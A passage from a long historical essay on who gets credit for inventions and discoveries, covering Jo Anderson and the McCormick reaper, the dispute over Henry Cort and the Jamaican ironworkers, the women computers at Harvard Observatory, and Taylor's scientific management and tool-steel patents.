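This is just what the company wanted to hear. Cyrus's brother Leander had run the factory for years while Cyrus received the honours, and in the 1870s he had begun gathering statements from old neighbours in Virginia to prove that their father, Robert, was the true inventor. Two historians of the company, Hutchinson and Hounshell, attribute this to jealousy. Daniel Ott, whose dissertation is about how the company told its own history, thinks Leander sincerely wanted to correct the record. Hanna was collecting testimony only on whether Cyrus or Robert was the inventor.

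Anderson's remarks about his own work are more useful, because neither side of the quarrel had any reason to invent them. He said he carried loose grain to the blacksmith's shop so that Cyrus could see how the model cut it. He didn't remember the famous first trial, but when they tried the machine on Billy Moore's farm, he walked beside it and raked off the cut grain from eight acres. When the McCormicks began building reapers for sale, he was "blower and striker" for the smith, working the bellows and swinging the heavy hammer.

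This suggests that Anderson helped build and test the reaper over several years. The interview doesn't cover whether he suggested any part of the design. Hanna doesn't appear to have asked, and Anderson, who depended on the family's goodwill, had little reason to raise the subject. Anderson could not read or write, which he said the law had not allowed, so he left no letters or notebooks to compare with the interview. Hanna thought him a superior man who would have made his mark in other circumstances, but Hanna never published the interviews, and they survive only in manuscript.

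This kind of work also deserves more credit than it gets in the legend, because the 1831 machine was not a finished invention. The McCormicks sold only one reaper in the 1830s, and they had to take it back from a dissatisfied customer. In Baltimore, Obed Hussey patented his own reaper in December 1833, about half a year before Cyrus, and by the end of the decade he was making as many as ten a year. Cyrus sold two in 1840 and later admitted that they weren't very useful. Years of rebuilding, much of it in the smithy at Walnut Grove where Anderson worked, turned the reaper into something farmers would buy. Rhodes links a sharp fall in the quality of the Walnut Grove machines in 1846 and 1847 to Robert's illness and death, which suggests that Robert mattered to the later machines too.

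The company nevertheless kept promoting Cyrus as the sole inventor. At the Chicago world's fair of 1893 it hung a banner claiming that every harvester of the day was based on his 1831 machine. Competitors complained, and the exhibition's jury made the company take it down. Three years later Cyrus's son nearly got his father's portrait onto the ten-dollar silver certificate, but the Treasury dropped the plan after rival manufacturers objected.

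The McCormick family gave Anderson some public recognition in 1931, when Cyrus's grandson, also called Cyrus McCormick, wrote in *The Century of the Reaper* that Anderson had helped to build the first machine. This is weak evidence about 1831, since the grandson was born after the elder Cyrus died and could only repeat what the family remembered. It does show that the family tradition included Anderson. The McCormicks could acknowledge an enslaved helper and still call Cyrus the inventor, which they could not have done if they had credited Robert with the invention.

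### The claim that Henry Cort took his process from Jamaica

Cort was a former navy pay agent who ran an ironworks near Portsmouth. He patented two methods for making wrought iron, the tough iron that smiths bought in bars and worked into anchors, hoops and tools. His 1783 patent covered bundling scrap iron, heating the bundle until the pieces would weld together, and passing it through grooved rollers. His 1784 patent covered puddling, in which a worker stirs molten iron until the impurities burn off. Puddling uses a reverberatory furnace, where the fuel burns apart from the metal so that coal does not contaminate the iron. The dispute mainly concerns the rolling.

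Jenny Bulstrode (2023), in *Black metallurgists and the making of the industrial revolution*, argues that Cort was not the inventor. Her case has five steps:

1. At John Reeder's foundry near Morant Bay in Jamaica, 76 Black metalworkers turned scrap into bar iron.
2. They did it by tying the scrap in bundles like sugar cane, heating it and feeding it through grooved rollers like those of a sugar mill.
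3. News of the foundry reached Cort at Portsmouth in November 1781.
4. In the spring of 1782 the governor had the foundry broken up, and naval ships carried off whatever was useful.
5. Cort borrowed heavily, announced a "grand secret" that December and applied for his patent in January 1783.

Newspapers around the world reported the claim, often in stronger terms. The Taipei Times (2023) wrote that the research suggested Cort had shipped his machinery to Portsmouth from the Jamaican foundry. Bulstrode herself wrote in the Jamaica Gleaner (2023) that 76 Black Jamaicans had developed the process in the 1770s. In *The origin of Henry Cort's iron-rolling process*, Oliver Jelf re-examined and transcribed her main sources, so readers can check most of the steps in her argument.

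#### The foundry and its workers

Bulstrode's account of the foundry itself largely holds up. Reeder established it in 1772 with the support of the Jamaican Assembly, because planters had to wait at least seven months for sugar machinery from England. By 1781 it was making a profit of £4,000 a year. Around 1850 his daughter wrote that he had at first told Bailey, the planter who put his name forward, that he was "quite ignorant of such a business". He then brought skilled men from England, and later dismissed all but two because his enslaved workers had learned the trade. Reeder himself wrote around 1789 that many of the workers were "perfect in every branch of the Iron Manufactory".

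Jelf complains that Bulstrode cuts that sentence short. Reeder went on to name the branches he meant: casting and turning such things as mill cases, cannon and boilers, and making wrought-iron anchors, gudgeons and axles. The list is impressive, but it does not include rolling.

Bulstrode and her critics also disagree about where the skill came from. Bulstrode emphasises that British slavers took many people from some of the major ironworking regions of West Africa. The iron historian King (2023), in *Jamaica puddling*, a discussion on the Historical Metallurgy Society's forum, thinks Reeder's sixty English artisans show that he meant to use English methods, and objects that Bulstrode gives no evidence that any of the enslaved were African ironmakers. van Laun, in *Comment to Dr Jenny Bulstrode's paper*, also traces the skills to England, possibly to Shropshire. The daughter's memorandum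 supports the critics on the training, but it also shows that the workers learned quickly, since the foundry soon ran almost entirely without the Englishmen.

Making bars from scrap did not in itself require a new process. Jelf cites a forge in Cumberland that was doing it in 1753. The usual method was to clean the scrap, heat it in a reverberatory furnace and beat it under a water-powered hammer, which fits what is known of Reeder's equipment. His profits also have ordinary explanations. He paid most of his workers nothing, had no competitor on the island, and supplied warships during a war.

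#### The rollers

The claim depends on grooved rollers, and no document shows that Reeder's works used them to roll iron. Bulstrode cites two documents as evidence. The land deed mentions mills driven by water, but water also drove hammers and bellows. The daughter's memorandum doesn't mention rollers of any kind. The editors of *History and Technology*, which published Bulstrode's paper, concede that no written source or archaeological find directly shows grooved rollers working iron there.

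They defend the inference on other grounds. The foundry made iron rollers for sugar mills, and its workers knew how cane went through them in bundles and handled scrap iron every day. The idea could plausibly have arisen this way. Jelf cites an objection from Anton Howes, a historian of invention. Sugar rollers usually stood upright, with grooves running along their length. Rollers for bar iron lie horizontally, with grooves running around them, so that the hot metal takes the shape of the groove as it passes through. The editors reply that horizontal sugar mills were increasingly common in Jamaica by the 1780s, which addresses the position of the rollers but not the direction of the grooves.

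Reeder may have avoided mentioning a rolling mill because Britain's Iron Act of 1750 banned them in its American colonies and because he spent years asking the British government for compensation. King thinks he may have had one, though perhaps without knowing it was illegal. But Reeder's petitions of 1782 and 1783 went to the Jamaican Assembly, which had lent him money for the foundry, and there he wrote only of his "machinery for making barr iron".

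Grooved rollers were not new. Van Laun points to an English patent of 1728 for passing bars between rollers with "notches or furrows". The editors accept that both grooved rollers and bundling scrap were old, but they consider the combination new.

#### The silence about an invention

Bulstrode devotes much more space to what iron meant to the workers than to how they worked it. She describes West African currencies made of bundled blades, oaths sworn on swords, and the ceremonies of the Maroons, communities of people who had escaped slavery and won their freedom by treaty. She covers the process in a few sentences and cites no source that describes anyone using it. Jelf contrasts this with the detail in Cort's patent and with the decades of costly trial and error by other ironmasters.

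The editors answer that slaveholders wrote the records, so a historian who accepts only what the records state will keep finding that enslaved people invented nothing. That is a real problem, and Ned's case shows how easily a name could have vanished. But the argument is weaker here, because Reeder, the slaveholder, had every reason to boast of such a process. He knew how to use the patent system and in 1786 patented a vessel for clarifying cane juice. He was ruined and spent the rest of his life petitioning for money. Ray Powell notes in *Jamaica puddling* that Cort's processes were already in use at the large Cyfarthfa works in Wales when Reeder petitioned the House of Commons in 1789. Reeder never said that Cort had copied them from Morant Bay, though it would have greatly helped his case.

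#### The ship

Bulstrode's account of how the news travelled begins with a Maroon named Kwasi, who was baptised as John Reeder on Christmas Day 1780 and killed the famous outlaw Three-Fingered Jack a month later. Bulstrode infers from the new name that Kwasi worked at the foundry, and supposes that talk of the killing spread word of the foundry. Jelf found nothing else to connect Kwasi with the foundry, and the newspaper report of the killing that Bulstrode cites doesn't mention it.

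In the paper as first published, John Cort, a relative of Henry's and master of the merchant ship *Abby*, then carried the news. Storm damage supposedly forced him to give up his voyage to Lancaster and put in at Portsmouth. Jelf checked the sources and found that the leaking ship that reached Portsmouth was a warship, the *Princess Royal*, whose captain reported that the merchant ships had parted from him in mid-Atlantic on 6 November. The *Abby* reached Lancaster on 21 November 1781, the same day the *Princess Royal* anchored off Portsmouth.

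The journal issued a correction, and the current text no longer names a messenger who brought "the talk of the island" to Portsmouth, only a ship, the *Princess Royal*. The editors maintain that the argument is unaffected because the navy linked Jamaica and Portsmouth, which it did. Henry Cort probably had relatives in Lancaster, and Powell notes that a Jane Cort of that town left him £100. News could have reached him that way, but nobody has found a letter or witness statement showing that it did, and King doubts that a casual observer could have passed on a technical process by word of mouth.

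#### The wreckage

In March 1782, as a combined French and Spanish force prepared to invade Jamaica, the governor, Archibald Campbell, had the foundry destroyed so that the enemy couldn't use it. Bulstrode adds a second motive, fear of Black rebellion, and cites Campbell's remark that an army in the mountains would be "formidable". But in the passage that Jelf transcribes, Campbell is plainly describing his own army, which he planned to withdraw to the mountains. The editors reply that planters always had rebellion in mind, which may well be true, but the passage doesn't show it.

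According to a letter of 1788, the authorities loaded "such of the *stock*" as the enemy might use onto naval ships and irrecoverably destroyed the rest of the works. Bulstrode replaces "such of the stock" with "anything". Jelf takes the stock to be finished goods, and Reeder's own list from 1782 marks howitzers, mortars and cannon as returned to him. The editors answer that stock for sugar plantations could have included rollers. Reeder's petition of 1783 makes it very unlikely that the bar-iron machinery went to Portsmouth. In it he complained that the machinery had been useless since the demolition and would remain so until someone came from England to repair it. He had already engaged one man, at a cost of £140, who died soon after arriving. The machinery was evidently still in Jamaica months after Cort had applied for his patent.

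#### Cort's own experiments

No notes of Cort's experiments survive. The main papers on his life record only that he "entered upon a variety of experiments" to make use of a large stock of old hoops, and then found the process. Bulstrode finds it suspicious that he borrowed £27,000 after November 1781, and that he later seemed not to know what his experiments had cost. King answers that Cort supplied the Portsmouth dockyard with ironware and that the navy paid its bills late in wartime, so he would have needed to borrow anyway. The missing notes leave room for doubt about how Cort got his idea, but they aren't evidence that it came from Jamaica.

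#### Where the dispute stands

The argument became bitter. Howes asked whether history had a replication crisis. The Telegraph (2023) quoted a demand that University College London, where Bulstrode teaches, investigate her. Lawrence Goldman attacked the paper on the website History Reclaimed in *Dr Bulstrode on Black Metallurgists and the Industrial Revolution* (2023). Bulstrode seems to have said little in reply. According to the forum post *Does History have a Replication Crisis?* (2023), she did not answer the criticisms directly but complained on Twitter of "misleading and inaccurate accusations".

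The journal's editors responded on Bulstrode's behalf, declaring their "unreserved support". The British Society for the History of Science's *BSHS Council statement on Black metallurgists* condemned a campaign of personal vilification and attributed the hostility to the subject of the research. Bulstrode did suffer abuse, and the society was right to object, but its statement doesn't address the rollers or the ship.

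Jelf circulated his rebuttal in 2023 as a master's student, and *Historical Metallurgy* published it in 2025 with van Laun's comment. Jelf calls the allegation against Cort baseless. Van Laun thinks the foundry did no rolling, though he sees signs that it used advanced English methods of making wrought iron with coal. *Henry Cort and the 'Black metallurgists'*, a preprint that answers the editors at length, concludes more mildly that Bulstrode's account "remains unproven". As of 2026, Bulstrode's paper remains published in its corrected form, and nobody has produced a document that shows iron passing through grooved rollers at Morant Bay.

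Bulstrode recovered some of the workers' names from the parish baptism registers, naming fourteen men. Jelf checked the same registers, ruled out four who belonged to a neighbouring plantation, and found the identification of Kwasi doubtful. The other nine appear in the entry for 2 July 1780 as the property of John Reeder of Morant Bay: Devonshire, Mingo, Mingo's son, Friday, Captain Jack, Matt, George, Jemmy and Jackson.

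## Women computers at the Harvard Observatory, 1881 to 1925

John Reeder's ironworkers are known from first names in a baptism register. The women who worked at the Harvard College Observatory a century later are much easier to trace because Edward Pickering, its director from 1877 to 1919, put their names in print. He often told readers and audiences which woman had found or measured what, but usually in a text he had signed himself, so anyone who copied only the signature left out the woman's name.

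The women were human computers, like those the US Army would hire in the 1940s. In 1893 the observatory had about forty assistants, seventeen of them women.

### From glass plate to printed catalogue

Williamina Fleming, a Scottish immigrant who had worked as a maid, joined the regular staff in 1881. According to *Williamina Fleming and the women computers at Harvard College Observatory* (Friedrich and McEachern, 2026), she came to organise the computers' work and oversee every stage of it. She described the routine in a paper for an 1893 astronomy congress in Chicago, reprinted in MacTutor's *Some papers by Mina Fleming*.

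At night, men photographed the sky on glass plates in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and at a station near Arequipa, Peru. During the day, the women compared each new plate with a star chart to check that it showed the region in the observer's log, entered it in a catalogue and filed it. They then took measurements from the plates. Evelyn Leland was measuring the brightness of about forty thousand faint stars, while Louisa Wells and Mabel Stevens matched the stars on the plates with those in older catalogues.

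For some plates, the observers put a prism in front of the telescope to spread each star's light into a spectrum, a small band crossed by lines. The women searched these spectra for oddities. A reddish star whose spectrum also had bright hydrogen lines was probably a variable, a star whose brightness changes. To test this, they compared the star's brightness from date to date on every plate of that part of the sky. Fleming pointed out that an astronomer at the eyepiece might have to wait years for the same evidence. Pickering confirmed each new variable before the observatory announced it.

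By 1906 Henrietta Leavitt was using another method, which the Harvard circular *Thirty-one new variable stars* (1906) describes. She laid a negative from one date over a positive from another. An unchanged star appears as a black dot covering a white one of the same size, so a star that has changed stands out.

Computers then converted the measurements into standard units, and Fleming checked, edited and proofread the results for the observatory's *Annals*. The first three directors had published eight volumes between them, and the number rose to nearly 100 under Pickering.

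The base wage for a woman computer was 25 cents an hour. Male assistants earned nearly five times as much, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Harvard College Observatory*. Fleming wrote in her journal in March 1900 that she was paid $1,500 a year while some of the men got $2,500. Over a six-day week, her salary came to about 69 cents an hour for the seven-hour day she had agreed to, or about 53 cents for the nine hours she says Pickering expected. When she raised the matter, Pickering told her that she had an excellent salary "as women's salaries stand". According to McGrath in *The First Computer*, she later apologised to him privately, explaining that she had only meant to tell him what women in respectable positions elsewhere earned.

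Pickering said in a speech that an observatory should be run as carefully as a railroad and could save a great deal by using "unskilled and therefore inexpensive labor" under supervision. This is close to Babbage's principle of paying only for the skill that each part of a job needs. But much of the labour was skilled. At least four of the women in a group photograph of about 1910 had college degrees, according to the caption in *The Spectrum of He$^+$ as a Proving Ground for Bohr's Model* (2024). Pickering had written in 1882 that many graduates of women's colleges had the training to make "excellent observers". Like de Prony, he rated the same kind of worker differently depending on whether he was recruiting or explaining how he saved money.

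### Fleming and the Horsehead Nebula

Plate B2312, taken on 6 February 1888, shows the area around Orion's Belt. Fleming found a large glowing cloud on it with "a semicircular indentation 5 minutes in diameter", about a sixth of the Moon's apparent width. The indentation is now known as the Horsehead Nebula.

Pickering published the find in the *Annals* in 1890 and credited Fleming. In 1895 the astronomer John Dreyer published a supplement to the standard catalogue of nebulae, which listed the discoverer of this object, number 434, as "Pickering". McGrath blames Dreyer's attitude to women, but Dreyer may have taken the name from the head of the article, which would explain the entry just as well. It isn't certain which Pickering he meant, since Edward's brother William had taken the photograph, according to MacTutor.

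Harvard corrected the credit in its own *Annals* in 1908, in a list that names Fleming as the Horsehead's discoverer. Dreyer's second supplement, published the same year, credited her and other Harvard staff for later finds but not for that one. Astronomers who used only the standard catalogue would still have read "Pickering".

Fleming did not know what she had found, but nobody else did in 1890 either. The observatory at first listed the notch as part of the bright cloud, and astronomers took years to understand that a dark cloud was blocking the light behind it. The historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich discussed a similar case in *Shapley's Impact* (1988). In the 1930s Sylvia Mussells was counting galaxies on Harvard plates when she noticed a smudge of very faint stars and showed it to Harlow Shapley, Pickering's successor, who realised that it was a new kind of galaxy. Gingerich thinks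 that historians are generally more interested in the person who recognises a discovery's importance than in the one who first sees it. That standard would give Shapley much of the credit for the smudge, but it would not support crediting Pickering with the Horsehead, because he hadn't recognised what it was either.

Fleming received plenty of recognition in her lifetime. The American Institute of Physics' *Williamina Fleming* credits her with more than 300 variable stars, ten novae and 59 nebulae. In 1899 she became curator of the plates and the first woman on Harvard's list of officers, which made the front page of the *Boston Herald*, and in 1906 the Royal Astronomical Society made her an honorary member. Yet the strange lines in the spectrum of Zeta Puppis, a star she had picked out, became known as the "Pickering series". Niels Bohr later explained them with his model of the atom.

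### Maury asks for full credit

Antonia Maury, a graduate of Vassar College, came to the observatory in 1888. Her late uncle, Henry Draper, had pioneered the photography of stellar spectra, and his widow was paying for the work at Harvard in his memory. Maury's job was to classify the spectra of the brighter stars. In an early paper quoted by Massive Science, Pickering thanked her for a careful study of the results and identified her as "a niece of Dr. Draper".

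Antonia Maury left the observatory in 1891 with her catalogue unfinished. According to the Harvard Plate Stacks' *Antonia Maury*, she said she was uncomfortable completing research that went unacknowledged. The encyclopedia entry *Antonia Maury* quotes a letter in which she told Pickering that she had worked out the theory "at the cost of much thought" and should have full credit for it. He replied that the observatory regularly acknowledged people who wrote "particular portions", but Maury wanted more than that. She came back in 1893 and again in 1895 to finish the work, and in 1897 her catalogue became the first volume of the *Annals* credited to a woman.

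Maury had advantages in this argument that Fleming, who had a son to support, did not. Maury could afford to leave, nobody else could easily finish her classification, and her aunt, who was paying for the work, wanted it done. Her success shows that Pickering would put a woman's name on the title page if she insisted, but that this was not his usual practice in the 1890s.

Pickering did not adopt Maury's system. It sorted stars in two ways at once, and Welther (2006), in *A Stellar Decade in the Career of Annie Jump Cannon*, explains that it did not suit the catalogue of 100,000 stars he was planning. Annie Jump Cannon, who joined in 1896, simplified Fleming's lettered classes for that purpose. Maury's extra distinction still turned out to matter. In 1905 the Danish astronomer Ejnar Hertzsprung found that the red stars among those she had labelled "c" were giants. He could praise her by name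 because her name was on the catalogue, and Woman Astronomer quotes him as calling her separation of these stars the most important advance in classification since the work of the pioneers Vogel and Secchi.

### Leavitt's 25 stars

Leavitt's best-known work concerned variable stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud, a patch of stars visible from the southern hemisphere. Using plates from Peru, she listed 1,777 variables in the two Magellanic Clouds in 1908 and worked out the periods of sixteen of them, meaning the time each took to brighten, fade and brighten again. *The Secret Lives of Cepheids* (2015) quotes her single sentence on the pattern she saw, that "the brighter variables have the longer periods". She thought sixteen stars too few for a general conclusion, but by 1912 she had periods for 25, and they showed the same pattern.

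Leavitt's result came out in March 1912 as Harvard College Observatory Circular 173. Pickering signed it, but according to its first sentence, quoted in *Henrietta Leavitt's classical Cepheid relation* (Majaess, 2026), the account "has been prepared by Miss Leavitt". The 1906 circular on new variables also named Leavitt in the text and had Pickering's name at the foot, so he doesn't seem to have singled out her discovery for his signature.

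The circular reports that the logarithm of the period rises by about 0.48 for each magnitude, the astronomer's unit of brightness. A star one magnitude brighter than another gives about 2.5 times as much light. Since 10 to the power 0.48 is about 3, a star with three times the period is about 2.5 times as bright. Compared with a star with a 5-day period, one with a 15-day period gives about 2.5 times as much light, and one with a 45-day period gives about 6.3 times as much.

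The choice of the Small Magellanic Cloud made this possible because its stars are all at roughly the same distance from Earth. If one looks brighter than another, it gives off more light. In different parts of the sky, one star may look brighter than another only because it is closer.

Leavitt estimated brightness by eye, on plates taken over many years. Breuval, Huang and Riess (2025), in *The Legacy of Henrietta Leavitt*, reconstructed her measurements from a 1905 notebook and found an average of 34 observations per star. One star went through more than 2,800 cycles over its 22 observations. Even so, her periods for 19 of the 25 stars agree with modern ones to about a hundredth of a day. The circular also suggested that the stars might lie closer to a straight line on a proper magnitude scale. Breuval and colleagues found that modern data and methods halve the scatter around the line.

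### Hertzsprung, Shapley and Hubble

The relation showed how bright these stars were relative to one another, but finding their true brightness required the distance to a few of them. Richard Anderson (2024), in *On Cepheid distances in the $H_0$ measurement*, describes Hertzsprung's 1913 attempt to measure such distances. Hertzsprung used similar variables in our own part of the Milky Way, called Cepheids, and estimated their distances from their apparent drift as the Sun moves through space. This gave him the true brightness of a Cepheid with a period of about 6.6 days, which he compared with Leavitt's stars of the same period.

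His calibration, as given in *The Unsettled Number* (2023), is

M = −0.6 − 2.1 log P

where P is the period in days and M is the absolute magnitude, the brightness a star would have if it were 32.6 light years away. (Brighter stars have lower magnitudes.) The 2.1 is Leavitt's result turned round, since 1 divided by 0.48 is about 2.1. For a period of 6.6 days the formula gives −2.3. Suppose an astronomer sees such a star at magnitude 12.7. It looks 15 magnitudes fainter than it would at 32.6 light years, which is a factor of a million in brightness. Brightness falls with the square of the distance, so the star is a thousand times farther away, at about 32,600 light years.

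Shapley, then at the Mount Wilson Observatory in California, recalibrated the relation in 1918. He used it to measure distances to star clusters and concluded that the Sun is far from the centre of the Milky Way. When Edwin Hubble found Cepheids in the Andromeda nebula in the 1920s, he asked Shapley for the latest calibration. The distance he calculated showed that Andromeda was a separate galaxy outside the Milky Way. In 1929 he used Cepheids again, as the basis for the distances that showed that the universe is expanding.

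Gingerich writes that Shapley neither discovered the relation nor was the first to apply it, but that through his dramatic results "he effectively made the period-luminosity relation his own". A caption in the American Institute of Physics' *Period-Luminosity Relation* still describes the curve as "established by Harlow Shapley in 1918". Shapley deserves credit for the calibration and for how he used it, but he was also responsible for its main error, which came from mixing two kinds of Cepheid. Walter Baade distinguished the two in 1952, which showed that Andromeda was twice as far away as astronomers had thought.

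Hubble credited Leavitt by name in his 1936 book, and James Jeans's textbook *Astronomy and cosmogony* attributes the discovery to "Miss Leavitt of Harvard". Specialists never forgot her, though the general public mostly did. Astronomers have recently begun to call the period-luminosity relation Leavitt's law, and the standard database of astronomical papers now lists the 1912 circular under Leavitt and Pickering, with her name first.

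### The letter of 1925

In 1925 the Swedish mathematician Gösta Mittag-Leffler wrote to Henrietta Leavitt that he intended to nominate her for the 1926 Nobel Prize in Physics. She had died of cancer in 1921. Shapley, the observatory's director, replied with news of her death, expressed his respect for her work and acknowledged that he had used her period–luminosity relation for his own early distance measurements. Papacosta (2004) drew on the letters in the Harvard archives for *Henrietta Leavitt (1868–1921)*.

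Some popular accounts add that Shapley hinted he deserved the credit himself for interpreting Leavitt's findings. Papacosta's summary includes no such hint. Both versions may come from the same passage, since a man describing what he did with a colleague's discovery can sound grateful or self-serving, depending on the reader. Leavitt's chances of winning the Nobel Prize are unknown. Hubble, who was far more famous, never won it.

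### Was Pickering generous?

In August 1898 Edward Pickering, the observatory's director, read a paper by Williamina Fleming to a conference at Harvard on a rare type of star, of which astronomers knew 92. When he had finished, he added that Fleming had discovered 78 of them, which she had left out of the paper. The audience burst into applause, and she came forward and took questions. Few directors of the time would have had a woman's paper to read. Fleming called him a "thoroughly capable scientific man" in the same journal in which she complained about her pay, and she had no obvious need to flatter him there, because Harvard was going to seal the journal in a time capsule. His habit of naming the women in print compares well with the cases behind the Matilda effect, in which women's names disappeared altogether.

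The journal is also the best evidence for the other side. On 3 March 1900 Fleming recorded that routine work, letters and editing had left her little time for the investigations that interested her most. Pickering had told her that she was more useful to the observatory doing that work, so she had handed her own measurements of variable stars to Leland and another computer. Pickering also seems to have meant his remark about unskilled labour, because on 2 March he had wanted to give some difficult measurements to an assistant with no experience of such work. Fleming thought they needed "considerable skill and patience" and proposed Leland.

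The astronomer Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin, who arrived at the observatory after Pickering's death, later wrote that he chose his staff "to work, not to think". Leavitt and Maury plainly did some thinking, but the remark was right about Fleming's complaint, which was that she did not decide what to think about. Pickering was open about who had found what, but he decided what to look for, and a computer needed his permission to follow up her own discovery.

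Payne-Gaposchkin, then Cecilia Payne, had better luck under Shapley. He suggested that she write a doctoral thesis, and although the head of Harvard's physics department refused to accept a woman as a candidate, she received her doctorate in astronomy in 1925. Evelyn Leland, who had taken over Fleming's work on variable stars, finished 36 years as a computer the same year.

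## Machinists' skill, from scientific management to numerical control

Frederick Winslow Taylor (1856–1915), a Philadelphia engineer who advised factories on organising work, thought that managers should know how to do a job as well as choose it. At the Harvard Observatory, the director had chosen the questions while the women knew how to read the plates. In *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), Taylor wrote that managers should collect the "traditional knowledge" that had belonged to their workmen, classify it, and reduce it to rules and formulas. Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, sets this beside Taylor's 1903 statement that "All possible brain work should be removed from the shop". A planning department would do the brain work and give each man written instructions. Like Babbage, Taylor wanted to separate the parts of a job that needed thought from the rest.

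Taylor thought workmen could make discoveries, but *The Principles of Scientific Management* argues that a workman who found a faster method would almost certainly keep it secret, because it let him earn more than the man beside him. Under Taylor's system, managers would work out the best method and teach it to everyone. That might well have been fairer to the other workers, but when a machinist's trick became a planning department rule, there was no reason for the rule to carry his name.

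### "Schmidt" and the pig iron

Taylor's favourite example, loading pig iron at Bethlehem Steel in Pennsylvania, involved hardly any traditional knowledge. The company hired him in 1898. Its labourers picked up cast bars of iron, called pigs, carried them up a ramp and dropped them into railway wagons. According to American Heritage's *Vell, Den, I Vas A High-priced Man*, the company expected each man to load 304 pigs of 92 pounds, or 12.5 tons, in a ten-hour day.

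Taylor decided that a good man should load 47.5 tons of pig iron a day. By his account, he picked out a labourer he called Schmidt and offered him $1.85 a day instead of $1.15 if he would lift, walk and rest exactly when told. Schmidt met the target and kept it up for years, loading about 1,157 pigs a day, or one every 31 seconds over ten hours. His output rose to 3.8 times its earlier level and his pay to 1.6 times, so the labour cost of loading a ton fell from 9.2 cents to 3.9.

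Taylor credited a law of heavy labouring, under which a man carrying 92-pound pigs of iron could be under load for only 42 per cent of the day. He thought that Schmidt was too stupid to know what "percentage" meant and so could not have discovered this himself, and that without guidance he would have tired himself out by noon. Taylor also wrote that Schmidt was building his own house before and after work.

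Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni tested the story in a 1974 article, *Taylor's Pig Tale*, using the original report on the job, which two of Taylor's assistants, James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle, wrote in June 1899. The assistants had ten strong men load a wagon at full speed. The men moved 16.5 tons in 14 minutes, a rate of 71 tons per man over ten hours. Gillespie and Wolle rounded this up to 75, took off 40 per cent for rest and delays, and arrived at 45 tons. Men who refused the new piece rate lost their jobs. The real Schmidt, a labourer named Henry Noll, did load about 45 tons a day.

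The 40 per cent looks like a round allowance. It can't have come from the law, which rested on curves that Carl Barth, another of Taylor's associates, drew in December 1899, six months after the report (Wrege, 1998, *Letter to the Editor*). Barth's data came from two extraordinary workers. Wrege and Hodgetts (2000) re-examined the primary sources in *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations* and concluded that the famous anecdote was erroneous.

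Noll did the lifting, Gillespie and Wolle did the timing and the arithmetic, and Taylor became famous for it. The episode is weak evidence that Taylor took over workmen's knowledge, since nobody seems to have asked Noll what he knew about carrying iron. It is better evidence that the assistants who did a study can be overlooked when there is a good story to tell about it.

Much of the story's polish may have come from Taylor's associate Morris Cooke. Wrege argues that Cooke wrote most of the *Principles*, starting from his own manuscript, and that Taylor wrote 29 pages. Taylor was credited as the author but promised Cooke the profits, and Wrege found the payments in the publisher's ledgers. Cooke, a former newspaper reporter, took the pig-iron story from talks Taylor gave at his house and added colour, so more of the content was Taylor's than the page count suggests.

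In *Scientific Management, Systematic Management, and Labor, 1880–1915*, Nelson (1974) found that what companies did under Taylor's system only superficially resembled what Taylor's book described.

### The Taylor–White patents

Taylor's work on cutting tools involved far more skill than loading iron. A lathe or milling machine shapes metal by cutting some of it away, and the faster it cuts, the hotter the tool gets. Steels containing chromium and tungsten kept their edge at higher temperatures than ordinary steel, but their makers warned customers not to heat them past a bright cherry red when hardening them.

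In October 1899, Taylor and his colleague Maunsel White applied for a patent on a process for heating tool steel that went against this advice. They said that the steel deteriorated between about 1,550 and 1,700 degrees Fahrenheit (840 to 930 Celsius), which they called the breaking-down point, but improved again above 1,725 degrees. They said a tool heated almost until it crumbled could cut one and a half to two and a half times as fast. They received two patents in 1901, and Bethlehem Steel, which held the rights, sued a machine-tool company for infringing them.

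Bethlehem lost *Bethlehem Steel Co. v. Niles-Bement-Pond Co* (1909), in which Judge Cross held that both patents were invalid. White himself testified that the steel was already on the market and that only the heating process was new. Cross found that the process was not new either, and that the breaking-down point did not exist. Even a professor who testified for Bethlehem had not heard of the breaking-down point until one of the company's lawyers told him about it in 1907.

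The ruling described how ordinary shops tested a new steel. A tool dresser, who forged and hardened the tools, would try it at one heat after another until he found the best, a practice the court called the "try it and see" rule. One of Bethlehem's own witnesses testified that he had tried heats from a low red up to white. Another described a young man named Hayes at the Crescent Steel Company who had tested steels from a dull red to the melting point and got the best results just short of melting. Seven witnesses testified that Crescent had been treating tools in this way more than two years before Taylor and White applied for their patents. Cross wrote that the patentees "did only what a multitude of others were doing."

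Cross was deciding whether the patents were valid, a narrower question than whether Taylor and White had achieved anything. He allowed that they might have made somewhat better tools than other people, but attributed this to Bethlehem's equipment, which the patents did not cover. He also admitted that the witnesses contradicted one another on almost every point. One engineer had written, in an article submitted as evidence, that a tool "handled just right" gave wonderful results and otherwise gave none. If the engineer was right, the process still needed a skilled tool dresser.

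The ruling took the legal claim away from Taylor and White without crediting anyone in particular, and the process kept their names. Historians have disagreed about how to divide the credit. Neck and Bedeian (1996), in *Frederick W. Taylor, J. Maunsell White III, and the Matthew Effect*, argue that White contributed as much as Taylor but received less credit because Taylor was famous. Wrege thinks the person denied credit was not White but Edmund Lewis, who was holding the tools in the fire on 31 October 1898 and, in Wrege's view, discovered the effect by accident.

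Wrege has good evidence that Lewis was there, because the handwriting on the record of that day's experiment matches Lewis's letters. He also found letters from 1899 in which Taylor urged Lewis's brother to get Lewis to resign, while Lewis was planning to apply for a patent himself. The evidence that Lewis made the discovery is weaker. It comes mainly from a chemist named John Hay, who had heard about it and wrongly believed that Lewis was dead. Lewis went on to work for Thomas Edison and died in 1931. Taylor testified that he and White had planned from the start to test every heat up to the melting point. If so, the man with the tongs was carrying out their plan. If Cross was right about the tool dressers, neither Lewis nor Taylor discovered the process.

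### Record-playback: the machinist on tape

Taylor gave machinists instructions, but they still turned the handles themselves. After 1945 engineers looked for ways to automate general-purpose machines, even for small batches of parts. The fullest history of their efforts is the historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued 2011).

Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated one solution in 1947. They took the name "record-playback" from an inventor called Leif Eric de Neergaard, who had applied for a patent two years before. It worked in three steps:

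1. A machinist made the first part by hand, or guided a stylus around a template.
2. Devices attached to the machine turned its movements in each direction into electrical signals, and a recorder stored them on magnetic tape together with a steady reference signal.
3. On playback, motors compared the machine's position with the tape and repeated the movements, to within a thousandth of an inch.

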